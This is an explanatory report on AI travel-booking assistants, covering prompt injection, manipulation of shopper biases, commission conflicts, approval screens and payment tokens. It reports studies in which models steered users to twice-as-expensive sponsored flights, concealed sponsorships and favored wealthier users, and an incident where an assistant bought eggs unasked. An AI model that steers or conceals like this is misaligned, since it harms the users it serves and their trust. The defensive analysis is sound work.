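When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, it was Anthropic's most resistant model yet on an outside test. Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table describes older models than a traveler would use in December.

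The chance that a particular booking goes wrong depends on how many pages contain attacks, as well as on these percentages. If one page in a thousand contained an attack and the assistant read 30 pages, a 3.77% success rate would affect about one trip in 900. The risk to one traveler would be small, but about 1,100 of every million trips would be affected. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and attackers could raise the actual share if the attacks were profitable.

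### When the platform and the sellers exploit the same bias

A platform that ranks offers can also take advantage of an assistant's biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, January 2026) models what happens when platforms and sellers both do this. Tacit collusion usually means that competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Affonso calls his version vertical because a platform and its sellers are at different levels of the same market.

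The simulation has one platform, six sellers and one AI shopper. In every round, the platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers bid for a good position. It can also award a badge or add a decoy, a poor offer that makes another look better. Each seller chooses a bid and how aggressively to tune its description. The platform and sellers don't communicate. Each tries different actions and, over time, more often repeats those that earned it more. Affonso ran the simulation 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each.

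The AI shopper is a formula, not a language model:

perceived value = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

As in the ACES choice model, a product with a higher value is more likely to be chosen. The bias term adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place, 1.20 for a badge and up to 1.50 for tuned wording. Wording has less effect in positions where the shopper pays less attention.

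Affonso measured how well consumers did by subtracting the price of the chosen product from its quality:

| Who learns to exploit the shopper | Consumer benefit | Change from a fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lost 37.1% when both the platform and the sellers learned, 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had added up. The platform decides which products get the favorable positions, and tuned wording works best in those positions.

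That also helps explain the surprising result for sellers on their own. A quality-based ranking puts the best products at the top, so tuned wording helps them most. Affonso adds that better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their wording. But in the paper's profit formula, sellers pay only for their bids, so that can't be the cause in the simulation.

Sellers' tactics still benefited consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the platform's ranking, but reduced consumers' benefit by 69.2% when bids alone determined the ranking.

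#### What comes from the assumptions

The size of these losses depends heavily on the numbers Affonso gave the shopper. Without bias, the shopper would choose the best of the six products only about 1.06 times as often as the worst. A place at the top adds 1.30 to a product's value, far more than any difference in quality and price, so it's unsurprising that position bias alone caused a 29.4% loss, 79% of the full effect.

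Affonso based the position bias on ACES, but the real models in ACES also responded strongly to price and ratings, and his shopper barely responds to either. When he tripled the weight on quality and made the biases equal in size, the extra loss from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 points.

Another problem with the platform-only result is that the platform has no profit to learn from. It earns a share of the winning seller's bid, but in this condition the sellers never bid, so by the paper's formula it earns nothing whichever ranking it chooses. The 27.0% loss may come from how the simulation chooses among equally unprofitable rankings. If so, the 19.7-point figure is also unreliable, because Affonso used the 27.0% to calculate it.

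The argument that no agreement is necessary doesn't depend on these numbers. A booking site can discover that selling top positions raises its income, and a hotel can discover that certain phrases bring bookings, without either knowing why the assistant responds. This would be hard to address under competition law, since a collusion case usually requires evidence of coordination. But the simulation can't show that any real platform and its sellers have ended up in this situation.

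Affonso's results suggest that reducing the shopper's biases helps more than human review. When he removed all the biases, the extra loss almost disappeared, falling to 0.7 points. When consumers overrode half of the shopper's recommendations, they still lost 15.1%.

### Defenses and their limits

#### Treat page text as data

An assistant should take facts from a page but never instructions. Developers can encourage this by marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The model still reads both kinds of text, however, so the method works only if the model treats the marked text differently.

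A stricter method is to copy only the price, room type and conditions into a table, which the assistant can also do to remove badges. Instructions to the assistant don't fit in a price field, and flattering wording is left out before the assistant chooses. But a false claim of "free cancellation" would still be copied into the table.

#### Look for manipulation

Software can also check the text before the assistant uses it. In GEO-Bench, a language model acting as a judge could tell every effective method apart from ordinary text. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of one type of CORE attack and 96.2% of another, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

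If 20 of 1,000 hotel descriptions were manipulative, the system would catch 18 or 19 of them, but with its 1.2% error rate it would also wrongly flag about 12 honest ones. Roughly 40% of the flagged hotels would have done nothing wrong, so the assistant should check a flagged claim before dropping the hotel. Two of the system's three developers also worked on CORE, so the system may do worse against methods they know less well.

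#### Check claims with independent sources

The assistant can look up an award on the awarding body's website or compare a hotel's review score across platforms. These checks work well for claims that someone else has recorded, but less well for a new family-run hotel, which may be honest and still have no reviews or press coverage.

Several sites may make the same claim about a hotel because they all copied the hotel's own description. If the assistant can't find an independent source, it should report the claim as the hotel's own.

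#### Verify sellers and reviewers

A platform can confirm that a hotel exists, that the person managing its page represents it, and that each reviewer has stayed there. These checks make impersonation and fake reviews harder. But the hotel's description can still be false, and the hotel can still pay real guests for praise.

A "verified" badge proves only a hotel's identity, not its quality, but it could also sway the assistant, as "overall pick" did in ACES. It is safer to have the assistant consider only verified hotels and ignore the badge when comparing them.

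#### Limit what the assistant can do

The Fable 5.1 system card warns that any assistant that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to prompt injection. Separating these abilities limits the damage. While the assistant searches for the example trip, it doesn't need the travelers' email, passport numbers or payment card, and a malicious page can't steal them at that stage if the assistant has no access to them.

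The assistant needs some of this information at checkout, but a program outside the model can restrict it to one seller and a maximum amount. An approval step then lets the travelers catch an unwanted extra or the wrong hotel before they book.

These limits are better at preventing theft than at preventing a biased choice. A $2,400 cap would stop a $5,000 charge, but the assistant could still choose a worse hotel for $1,000 because of a fake award. To catch that, the travelers would need to see the runners-up and the source of the award claim.

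## Who pays the assistant

A hotel that wants bookings from an assistant can tune its page or pay the company that runs the assistant. If it pays, the company earns money from the sellers it compares for travelers. This is a conflict of interest even if the company never acts on it, because the best offer for travelers may not be the most profitable one for the company.

### What each source of income rewards

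| Source of income | What it rewards | How it could hurt the travelers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Users who renew, and tasks that take little computing power | The assistant stops searching too soon |
| Commission | Completed bookings, especially expensive ones with sellers that pay | It recommends a more expensive flight, or books when waiting would be better |
| Advertising | Time spent with the assistant, and clicks on ads | An advertiser's hotel gets attention ahead of a better one |
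| Ownership by a booking platform | Sales on that platform | A cheaper room on another site never comes up |

Companies can combine these. OpenAI, for example, sells subscriptions and also shows ads to some users. Meta plans to fund Muse with commissions.

Booking.com owns the assistant Lola and earns money when a traveler books through its platform, so it has little reason to let Lola mention a lower price on the hotel's own website. That doesn't prove Lola hides such prices, but booking platforms already sell prominent placement to hotels. *Impact of OTA Bias and Consolidation on Consumers* describes sites where the top positions go to the hotels that paid the most. Eisfeld, who studied hotel rankings on Expedia, notes that most clicks and purchases happen under a site's default ranking. An assistant that reads offers in that order could pass the bias on to the traveler.

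Investors can have an interest too. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). ChatGPT users often ask about products that Amazon sells.

### Two equally good flights

Suppose airlines A and B both offer flights for the example trip that cost $1,380 with bags and land at the same time. Airline A pays the assistant's company a 6% commission, and airline B pays nothing. If the assistant recommends A, the company earns $82.80 and the travelers lose nothing.

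Now suppose B lowers its price to $1,330. B is the better choice for the travelers, but the company still earns money only if they book A. The company would gain $82.80 by persuading them to book A, which would cost them an extra $50. A company that gave its own income the same weight as the travelers' money would recommend A until B was more than $82.80 cheaper.

| The travelers can see | The travelers can't see |
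|---|---|
| The recommended flight and its price | The commission |
| Any other flights the assistant shows | Flights it left out |
| A disclosure, if the company makes one | The company's instructions to the model |
| Prices they look up themselves | What it would have recommended without the commission |

When the prices are equal, a single recommendation reveals nothing, because an unbiased assistant would also pick A about half the time.

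The conflict comes mostly from the difference between the two commission rates. If both airlines paid 6%, the company would earn $82.80 from A and $79.80 from the cheaper B, so it would gain only $3 by steering the travelers to A. A flat fee per booking, the same for every airline, would remove that $3 gain too.

### Airline reservation screens

Travel agents once faced a similar problem. In the mid-1970s, US airlines discussed building a shared reservation system for travel agents, but United and American withdrew and each built its own, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990). United's Apollo and American's Sabre came to handle most of the domestic ticket revenue that agents booked.

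*Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that before 1984, airline-owned reservation systems could list their owners' flights first. Travel agents relied on these listings, so they booked more of those flights for the customers who relied on them.

#### How much the ranking mattered

An analysis for United estimated that the airline's revenue rose by 13% when a travel agency used United's system, Apollo, instead of another airline's. United later objected that this figure included sales it would have lost if the agency had chosen a rival's system, and that only about half of the increase was new business. GAO concluded that the evidence was too weak to support any particular estimate.

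The 13% also doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone, since owning the system brought other advantages, such as data on competitors' bookings. But regulators had little doubt that a better position led to more bookings, even though travel agents were professionals who could read further down the list. According to a 1997 notice in the Federal Register, agents were more likely to book a flight with a better position even if a competing flight suited the customer better.

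#### The US rules

In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, required reservation systems to display flights without bias and charge all airlines the same booking fees. It also made the owners share the data their systems generated. United and American responded by setting uniform fees that were much higher than many airlines had paid before, and competitors complained that some bias remained.

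Even so, the Department of Justice later found that the display rules appeared to have achieved their goals without serious enforcement problems or harmful side effects.

The government nevertheless dropped the rules in 2004. By then, US airlines had sold their shares in the reservation systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules in January and the ban on biased displays in July. The department recognized that a system without an airline owner could still take money to rank one airline above another. An assistant that belongs to no airline or platform could do the same.

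A weaker rule followed in 2016. eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) allows a site that combines several airlines' flights to favor some of them only if it discloses this at the top of every results page. The site must also give the most prominent places to the flights that best fit the user's search. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026.

The rule covers any ranking factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity", which seems to include a commission that only some airlines pay. But the rule addresses search displays and doesn't mention assistants, so it's unclear whether it applies to a conversational answer that names a single flight.

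#### The European rules

Europe adopted a code for reservation systems in 1989 and replaced it with EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009), which is still in force. It is stricter than the US rule. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2007)709*, a system's main display may not rank flights by anything related to the airline's identity, even if the bias is disclosed. Travel agents must also show consumers a neutral display unless the consumer asks for something else.

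The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (May 2026) would replace that code and extend neutral ranking to consumer booking sites for planes, trains, buses and ships. It would ban sites from favoring their own services or selling prominent placement, and would allow advertising only under certain conditions. According to the European Parliament's *Multimodal booking* (2026), the default ranking criteria would include final price, travel time, emissions, departure time and accessibility.

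The proposal covers only transport, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from favoring a hotel. It also exempts small and medium-sized companies, and it needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states.

### Telling a model to favor a sponsor

An assistant's company can bias its recommendations by giving it an instruction, without building a biased screen. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families respond to such an instruction. They set up the models as flight-booking assistants, told them that the booking site had deals with certain airlines, and encouraged but didn't order them to favor those airlines.

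In the first experiment, a user asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

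In the second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor, while the model had information about a sponsored alternative. The last column below shows how often the models that brought up the alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship. It averages the study's figures for different users and reasoning levels.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship |
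|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five but almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Across all models, the average concealment rate was 65% for sponsorship and 21% for price. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a user who only checked the facts would have found nothing wrong.

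#### Richer users got the expensive flight more often

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. More reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for the well-off users by 17.5 percentage points.

To separate the user's interests from the company's, the researchers fitted this model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × commission

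Here α is the model's starting tendency, β is the weight it gives to the user's money and γ is its response to the commission in dollars. Most models responded to the user's wealth but responded inconsistently to the commission.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and found the same pattern. For a user with $500, it recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time at a 1% commission and 10% of the time at a 20% commission. For a user with $200,000, the figures were 93% and 90%.

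The size of a commission may be a poor predictor of how strongly the model favors a sponsor, because an instruction to favor the sponsor can be enough on its own. A user who mentions a generous budget may also get more expensive recommendations.

#### What the experiments can't show

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* correctly objects that the researchers told the models to favor sponsors, so the study shows that models follow instructions, not that any real product steers its users. The study measures what would happen if a company gave such an instruction, and it contains no evidence that OpenAI or Google does.

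But when the researchers encouraged models to promote payday lenders to people in financial trouble, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of trials, while the other models tested did so in more than 60%. A model's training can therefore limit how much it promotes a sponsor.

The concealment figures are uncertain because they depend on which language model judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 33% as concealing the sponsorship and GPT-OSS-120B only 5%. Estimates of how often the assistants had recommended the sponsored flight also varied, from 47% to 71%, though even 47% is high for a flight that costs twice as much.

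### What the companies do now

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee. OpenAI said that its product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the fee didn't affect them (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift*, 2025), but outsiders couldn't verify this.

Forrester reports that OpenAI removed direct checkout from ChatGPT on March 4, 2026, and moved purchases to merchants' own apps. A spokesperson described the change as a way to "better meet merchants and users where they are", according to The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*.

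In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay for purchases. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of those purchases for now, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026), which cites CNBC. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) also reports that OpenAI "initially" won't take a share. If OpenAI later starts taking one, a conflict of interest could arise without any visible change in the product.

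#### Advertising and published rules

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. They reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to Maier and colleagues. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed companies' official policies in May:

| Company | Published policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads may appear below ChatGPT's answers for users on the Free and Go plans |
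| Anthropic | No ads beside Claude's conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placement |

The survey found no official documentation of paid ads in Google's Gemini app or xAI's Grok. It also found no company that publicly described auctioning places inside the text of an answer. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft state that sponsored content shouldn't influence ordinary answers.

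These rules put the user ahead of the advertiser, but the companies promise this only for their own products. A travel company can build an assistant on the same models and write its own instructions, as Wu and colleagues did. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 28% of their trials, although Anthropic promises that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers in its own app. A traveler therefore needs to know both which model an assistant uses and the policy of the company that runs it.

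### The case for commissions

Commissions can also help travelers. They let people who travel once a year use an assistant without subscribing. Unlike a subscription, a commission pays the company only when a booking goes through, so the company has a reason to find an offer the traveler will accept and to get the checkout to work.

*Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) shows that a ranking can increase both a platform's revenue and its customers' welfare by making people more likely to find something worth buying. Position matters more for some products than others, so a platform can put products where they gain the most.

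Limits on advertising can backfire. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a company that chooses its prices, advertising and service quality together. Less advertising would be better for users if quality stayed the same, but the company can change its plans in response to a limit. When some users receive a service of no value, a slightly tighter limit leaves consumers worse off overall. This result is theoretical and covers only small changes from an unregulated level, so it doesn't show that a complete ban would hurt users.

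Companies also lose customers if their recommendations are bad, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. This restrains companies when travelers notice the problem, but less so when travelers never see the $1,330 flight.

The argument for commissions is strongest when every seller pays on the same terms, because the company then earns money from bookings but has little reason to favor one seller over another. The argument doesn't justify recommending airline A when airline B is $50 cheaper.

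### Testing the remedies

#### Disclosure

A label lets users discount a sponsored recommendation if they notice it and know what to do with it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) with 2,012 people who chose an e-book to keep. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models.

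| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

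The detection score is the percentage of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 percentage points with the warning and labels, too little to distinguish from chance. In ACES, however, AI assistants were somewhat less likely to choose a product when it had a "sponsored" badge.

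The experiment may understate how effective disclosure would be for a flight. Participants had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, which were no worse on average than the others and cost them nothing extra. A label would be more useful if it stated the consequences: "We earn $82.80 if you book this flight. A similar one costs $50 less."

#### Separating ads from recommendations

The same experiment gives better support for keeping ads out of the model's advice. Sponsored books did only slightly better than chance when the chat listed them first in neutral language, but far better when the model argued for them.

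A company could build this separation into an assistant by withholding payment data from the part that chooses offers. The assistant would pick a flight, and another program would then check whether a commission was due. Ads could appear below the answer, as they do in ChatGPT.

The company can still decide which sellers the assistant can search. If the company connects it only to airlines that pay, the assistant can rank their flights fairly and still never find airline B.

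#### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. In a report described in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that assistants should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company. The draft AI AGENT Act would also have assistants act in their users' best interests.

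One objection to regulating these assistants is that nobody understands the models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if a company can't make its assistant act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it rather than a reason to leave it unregulated.

Telling an assistant to be loyal may not be enough to meet such a duty. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in most cases, sometimes more than 90% of the time. A company would therefore have to test what its assistant does.

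The duty would be easiest to enforce when offers differ only in price. Recommending a flight over an identical one that costs $50 less would be a clear violation. With hotels, the company could argue that a better location justified the higher price. A written brief that states how much extra a better location is worth would make that argument easier to check.

#### Outside audits

Suppose an auditor shows the assistant 400 pairs of equally good flights and randomly decides which flight in each pair pays a commission. An unbiased assistant would choose the paying flight about half the time, and chance would rarely move the result by more than five percentage points. If the assistant chose it 60% of the time, the commission would almost certainly be the reason, since random assignment rules out a preference for an airline or list position as the cause.

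The auditor would need the company's cooperation to set the commissions and see the instructions. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest testing with both rich and poor users, since an assistant may treat them differently. The auditor would have to repeat the audit after every model update, and the company would have to provide the same version that the public uses.

#### Paying for the assistant

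A subscription gives the company a reason to please its users, but the company can still take commissions. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how much the traveler would lose without it. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a biased free assistant adds $50 to each trip, the traveler would need to take almost five trips a year to break even. For someone who takes one trip a year, checking the price on a second site is cheaper.

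#### Asking for a table first

Users can also reduce the effect of a sponsor through their own instructions. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the flight test, using ten open-weight models:

| The user's request | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
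| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The table request eliminated sponsored recommendations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o in the company's instructions to serve only the customer lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

The table probably explains only part of the improvement, since the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction worked almost as well alone. Travelers who care about more than price can give the assistant a different rule, such as one based on the $30 a night that the example travelers would pay for a central hotel.

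The test was also easy in one respect, because the model was always given both flights. If the company keeps a flight out of the search, a table can't include it. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit how much sponsors can overcharge, but many of those sites earn commissions too. Travelers are therefore better off checking at least one price directly with an airline or hotel that the assistant didn't recommend.

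## Approving and paying

Once the assistant has chosen a flight and a hotel, it can pay for them or ask the user first. Answering takes the user a few seconds and may prevent a mistake that costs hundreds of dollars. But if the assistant asks about everything, the user may start pressing "approve" without reading.

### When to stop and ask

The assistant can weigh what a question is likely to save against what it costs. It should ask if:

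p × q × L > c

- p is the chance that the booking is wrong.
- q is the chance that the user, when asked, would notice the mistake.
- L is the loss if the wrong booking goes through.
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

Suppose p is 3%, q is 70% and an interruption costs the user $0.50. For the $935.76 nonrefundable hotel room, asking saves an average of 0.03 × 0.7 × $935.76, or about $19.65, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong restaurant reservation would cost the travelers $5, asking saves about $0.11, so the assistant should book the table without asking. With these values, asking is worthwhile whenever the possible loss exceeds about $24.

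The possible loss can be very different from the price. A refundable room costs nothing to cancel, but only before the deadline. If there is a 30% chance that the travelers don't discover a mistake by then, the average loss on a wrong $960 room is $288, and asking saves about $6. A $20 airport bus booked for the wrong time could make them miss flights worth $1,380.

The 3% is invented and probably too low for a complicated trip. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on DeepPlanning, made mistakes in more than a third of its itineraries. An assistant can't reliably judge its own chance of error, but the company that runs it could estimate p from past bookings and use a higher value when sources disagree or the request is ambiguous.

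If a user approves everything without reading, q is close to zero, and under the rule the assistant should not ask for approval. The average loss from mistakes on the hotel booking is then the full $28.07 (3% of $935.76), compared with $8.42 if the assistant asks an attentive user. Asking an inattentive user would barely reduce the loss, so the assistant needs a clearer approval screen or a check by another program, or the user should make the purchase personally.

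### Why people stop reading

At an error rate of 3%, about one booking in 33 is wrong, so someone who books once a month would go almost three years, on average, before seeing an error. Until then, approving without reading gives the same result as reading carefully and takes less time. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

People can also carry the habit of approving without checking carefully from small purchases to large ones. Suppose the assistant asks about 20 trivial matters during a trip, and this lowers the chance that the user notices a mistake in the hotel booking from 70% to 30%. Asking about the hotel then saves $11.23 less. Spread over the 20 requests, that adds about $0.56 to the cost of each one, which is more than the cost of the interruption itself.

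A more reliable assistant gives its user even less reason to read before approving. If the share of bookings with a mistake (p) falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the user's chance of catching a mistake (q) drops from 70% to 10%, the share of bookings that go through with a mistake still falls from 0.9% to 0.27%. Travelers are better off overall, but approval now contributes very little to their safety.

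A 70% chance of noticing is also optimistic for subtle problems. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the average detection score was only 35.1%, even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. A wrong date is easier to spot than a biased recommendation, so q should vary with the type of mistake.

Frequent approval requests can lead users to turn approval off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, who get frustrated by the interruptions and switch to a mode that removes the restrictions. If a travel assistant had a similar setting, a traveler tired of confirming every seat choice could stop confirming anything.

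### An approval screen that reveals mistakes

A button with the text "Book this hotel?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A useful screen puts the details most likely to be wrong next to each other. For the example trip with the nonrefundable room, it could look like this, with invented dates:

| Detail | What the screen shows | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Both travelers, spelled as in their passports | A nickname or a missing second guest |
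| Dates | Thursday, May 6, to Tuesday, May 11, 2027; five nights | A swapped day and month |
| Flight | Lands Thursday at 4:40 pm local time; two checked bags included | A late arrival or a fare without bags |
| All-in price | Hotel €790, about $935.76 with the card fee; whole trip about $2,315.76 | A missing fee or a trip over budget |
| Cancellation | No refund for the hotel after booking | Terms copied from another rate |
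| Runner-up | The same room with free cancellation for $960 | A trade-off the travelers would make differently |
| Not checked | Whether the hotel has an elevator; fares from an airline that blocks assistants | A gap the travelers may want to fill |

Putting the weekday next to each date makes a mistake easier to see, since few people remember which weekday May 6 falls on. The hotel will charge in euros, so the travelers should approve the euro amount and treat the dollar figure as an estimate.

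The program should fill in the screen from the seller's final checkout page, not from the assistant's notes. In the DeepSeek-V3 run described earlier, a summary based on the model's notes would have shown a return flight from Seattle, and the user would have unknowingly approved one from San Francisco.

Showing the runner-up gives the user a choice. A user who sees that free cancellation costs $24.24 has to think about the booking, whereas it is easy to say yes to a single offer. The line on what the assistant didn't check is useful only if it is short and specific. Users would soon ignore a standard warning that "details may be inaccurate" because it would appear every time.

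Extra detail makes the approval screen harder to read, so the program can compare the booking with the user's brief and put any differences at the top. If the user asked for a flight landing before 6 pm and the only one left lands at 6:20, the arrival time should appear above the passenger names. The screen can hide less important details, such as the hotel's phone number, behind a link.

One approval for the whole trip also works better than separate requests for each part. The flight and hotel share a budget, so the travelers can't judge a $935.76 room without knowing what the flights cost. Payment may still require two confirmations if the sellers are different, but the travelers can decide once, after seeing all the prices.

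### When current assistants ask

Users can choose what a dot may do on its own and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. At the launch in September 2026, OpenAI said that users can set their preferences in Custom Rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only after the user approves.

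The same division would suit travel. A dot could watch fares and read hotel policies without asking, then stop before it changes anything. For the example trip, the travelers could express this in a rule such as:

> Search, compare and fill in forms without asking. Ask us before you pay, accept a nonrefundable rate, share a passport number, or change or cancel a booking. You can make a free reservation without asking if we can cancel it up to the day of the reservation.

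Even a careful rule can be ambiguous. Some hotels keep the price of one night if a guest cancels, and a rule about "nonrefundable" bookings may or may not cover that. "Ask before you accept any rate with a cancellation charge" is clearer.

A separate check can help because it doesn't rely on the part of the system that made the mistake, and it can also reduce interruptions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. With a second model reviewing those actions, only three interrupted the user. A travel assistant may not get the same benefit, because a coding assistant works in a restricted environment where most actions are harmless. A reviewing model can detect a payment to the wrong seller, but it has no information on whether the travelers would rather pay $24.24 more for free cancellation.

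ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's older assistant from 2025, asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase or sending an email, according to AARP, the US organization for older people. OpenAI also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* covers the assistants that companies build for their employees, and describes human approval as the default for actions that change something. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet from its payment service, Link, that lets the user review each spending request on the web or in a phone app.

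| Product | What needs the user's approval |
|---|---|
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase; the user sets what else a dot may do on its own |
| ChatGPT agent | Purchases, emails and other actions with real-world consequences |
| OpenAI's workplace assistants | Actions that change something, unless the assistant's author changes the setting |
| Meta's Muse | Purchases |
| Link's wallet for assistants | Each spending request |

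Most of these rules depend on the kind of action rather than the size of the possible loss. An assistant that asks before every purchase will ask about a $3 bus ticket, but it may not ask about a hotel reservation that costs nothing today and carries a $200 no-show charge. A better rule would require approval for any action that commits the user to a possible payment, with an exception for small amounts.

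In an early incident without effective approval, OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who hadn't wanted it to buy them. If the full $31 counts as the loss, the rule gives $0.65 at a 3% error rate. This is slightly more than the $0.50 cost of an interruption, so the assistant should have asked even if such mistakes were rare.

A model that decides when to ask for approval can fail to ask. A wallet outside the model avoids this problem by withholding the means of payment until the user approves.

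### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as a way for assistants to pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. At launch, it was available through dots to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or older with an eligible US card.

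Suppose the travelers have added their card and asked a dot to book the nonrefundable room. The purchase then has five stages:

1. **Review.** The travelers look at the items, the total and the card that the dot will use.
2. **Identity check.** One of them approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method.
3. **Record of consent.** The approval creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
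4. **Payment token.** The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date.
5. **Charge.** The hotel receives the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

The review is the only stage that can catch a wrong date or an unsuitable room. The identity check stops someone else from using the phone to book a trip, but it can't show that the right person read the details. Face ID may make approval more automatic, since people use it to unlock their phones many times a day.

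The total on the screen may also leave out the card issuer's $27.26 foreign purchase fee, so the assistant should include the fee in its own summary before the travelers open the wallet to pay.

#### What the payment token protects

Without a token, an assistant has to type the real card number into a seller's form. Anyone who steals the number from the assistant's records or the seller's database may be able to use it elsewhere. With ChatGPT Wallet, neither the dot nor the seller has access to the number.

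Companies can restrict tokens further. Link's wallet can give an assistant a card number that works only once. Under the partnership Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, Visa ties each token to a particular assistant, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. If the card network enforces that tie, a thief can't simply copy the token and use it with different software.

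A secure token protects the card, but an assistant can still use it to pay for the wrong hotel. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card keeps its rewards and its protections for eligible disputes. Constantin reports that the seller, not OpenAI, still handles prices, delivery, returns and customer service.

### When a fraud filter rejects a real purchase

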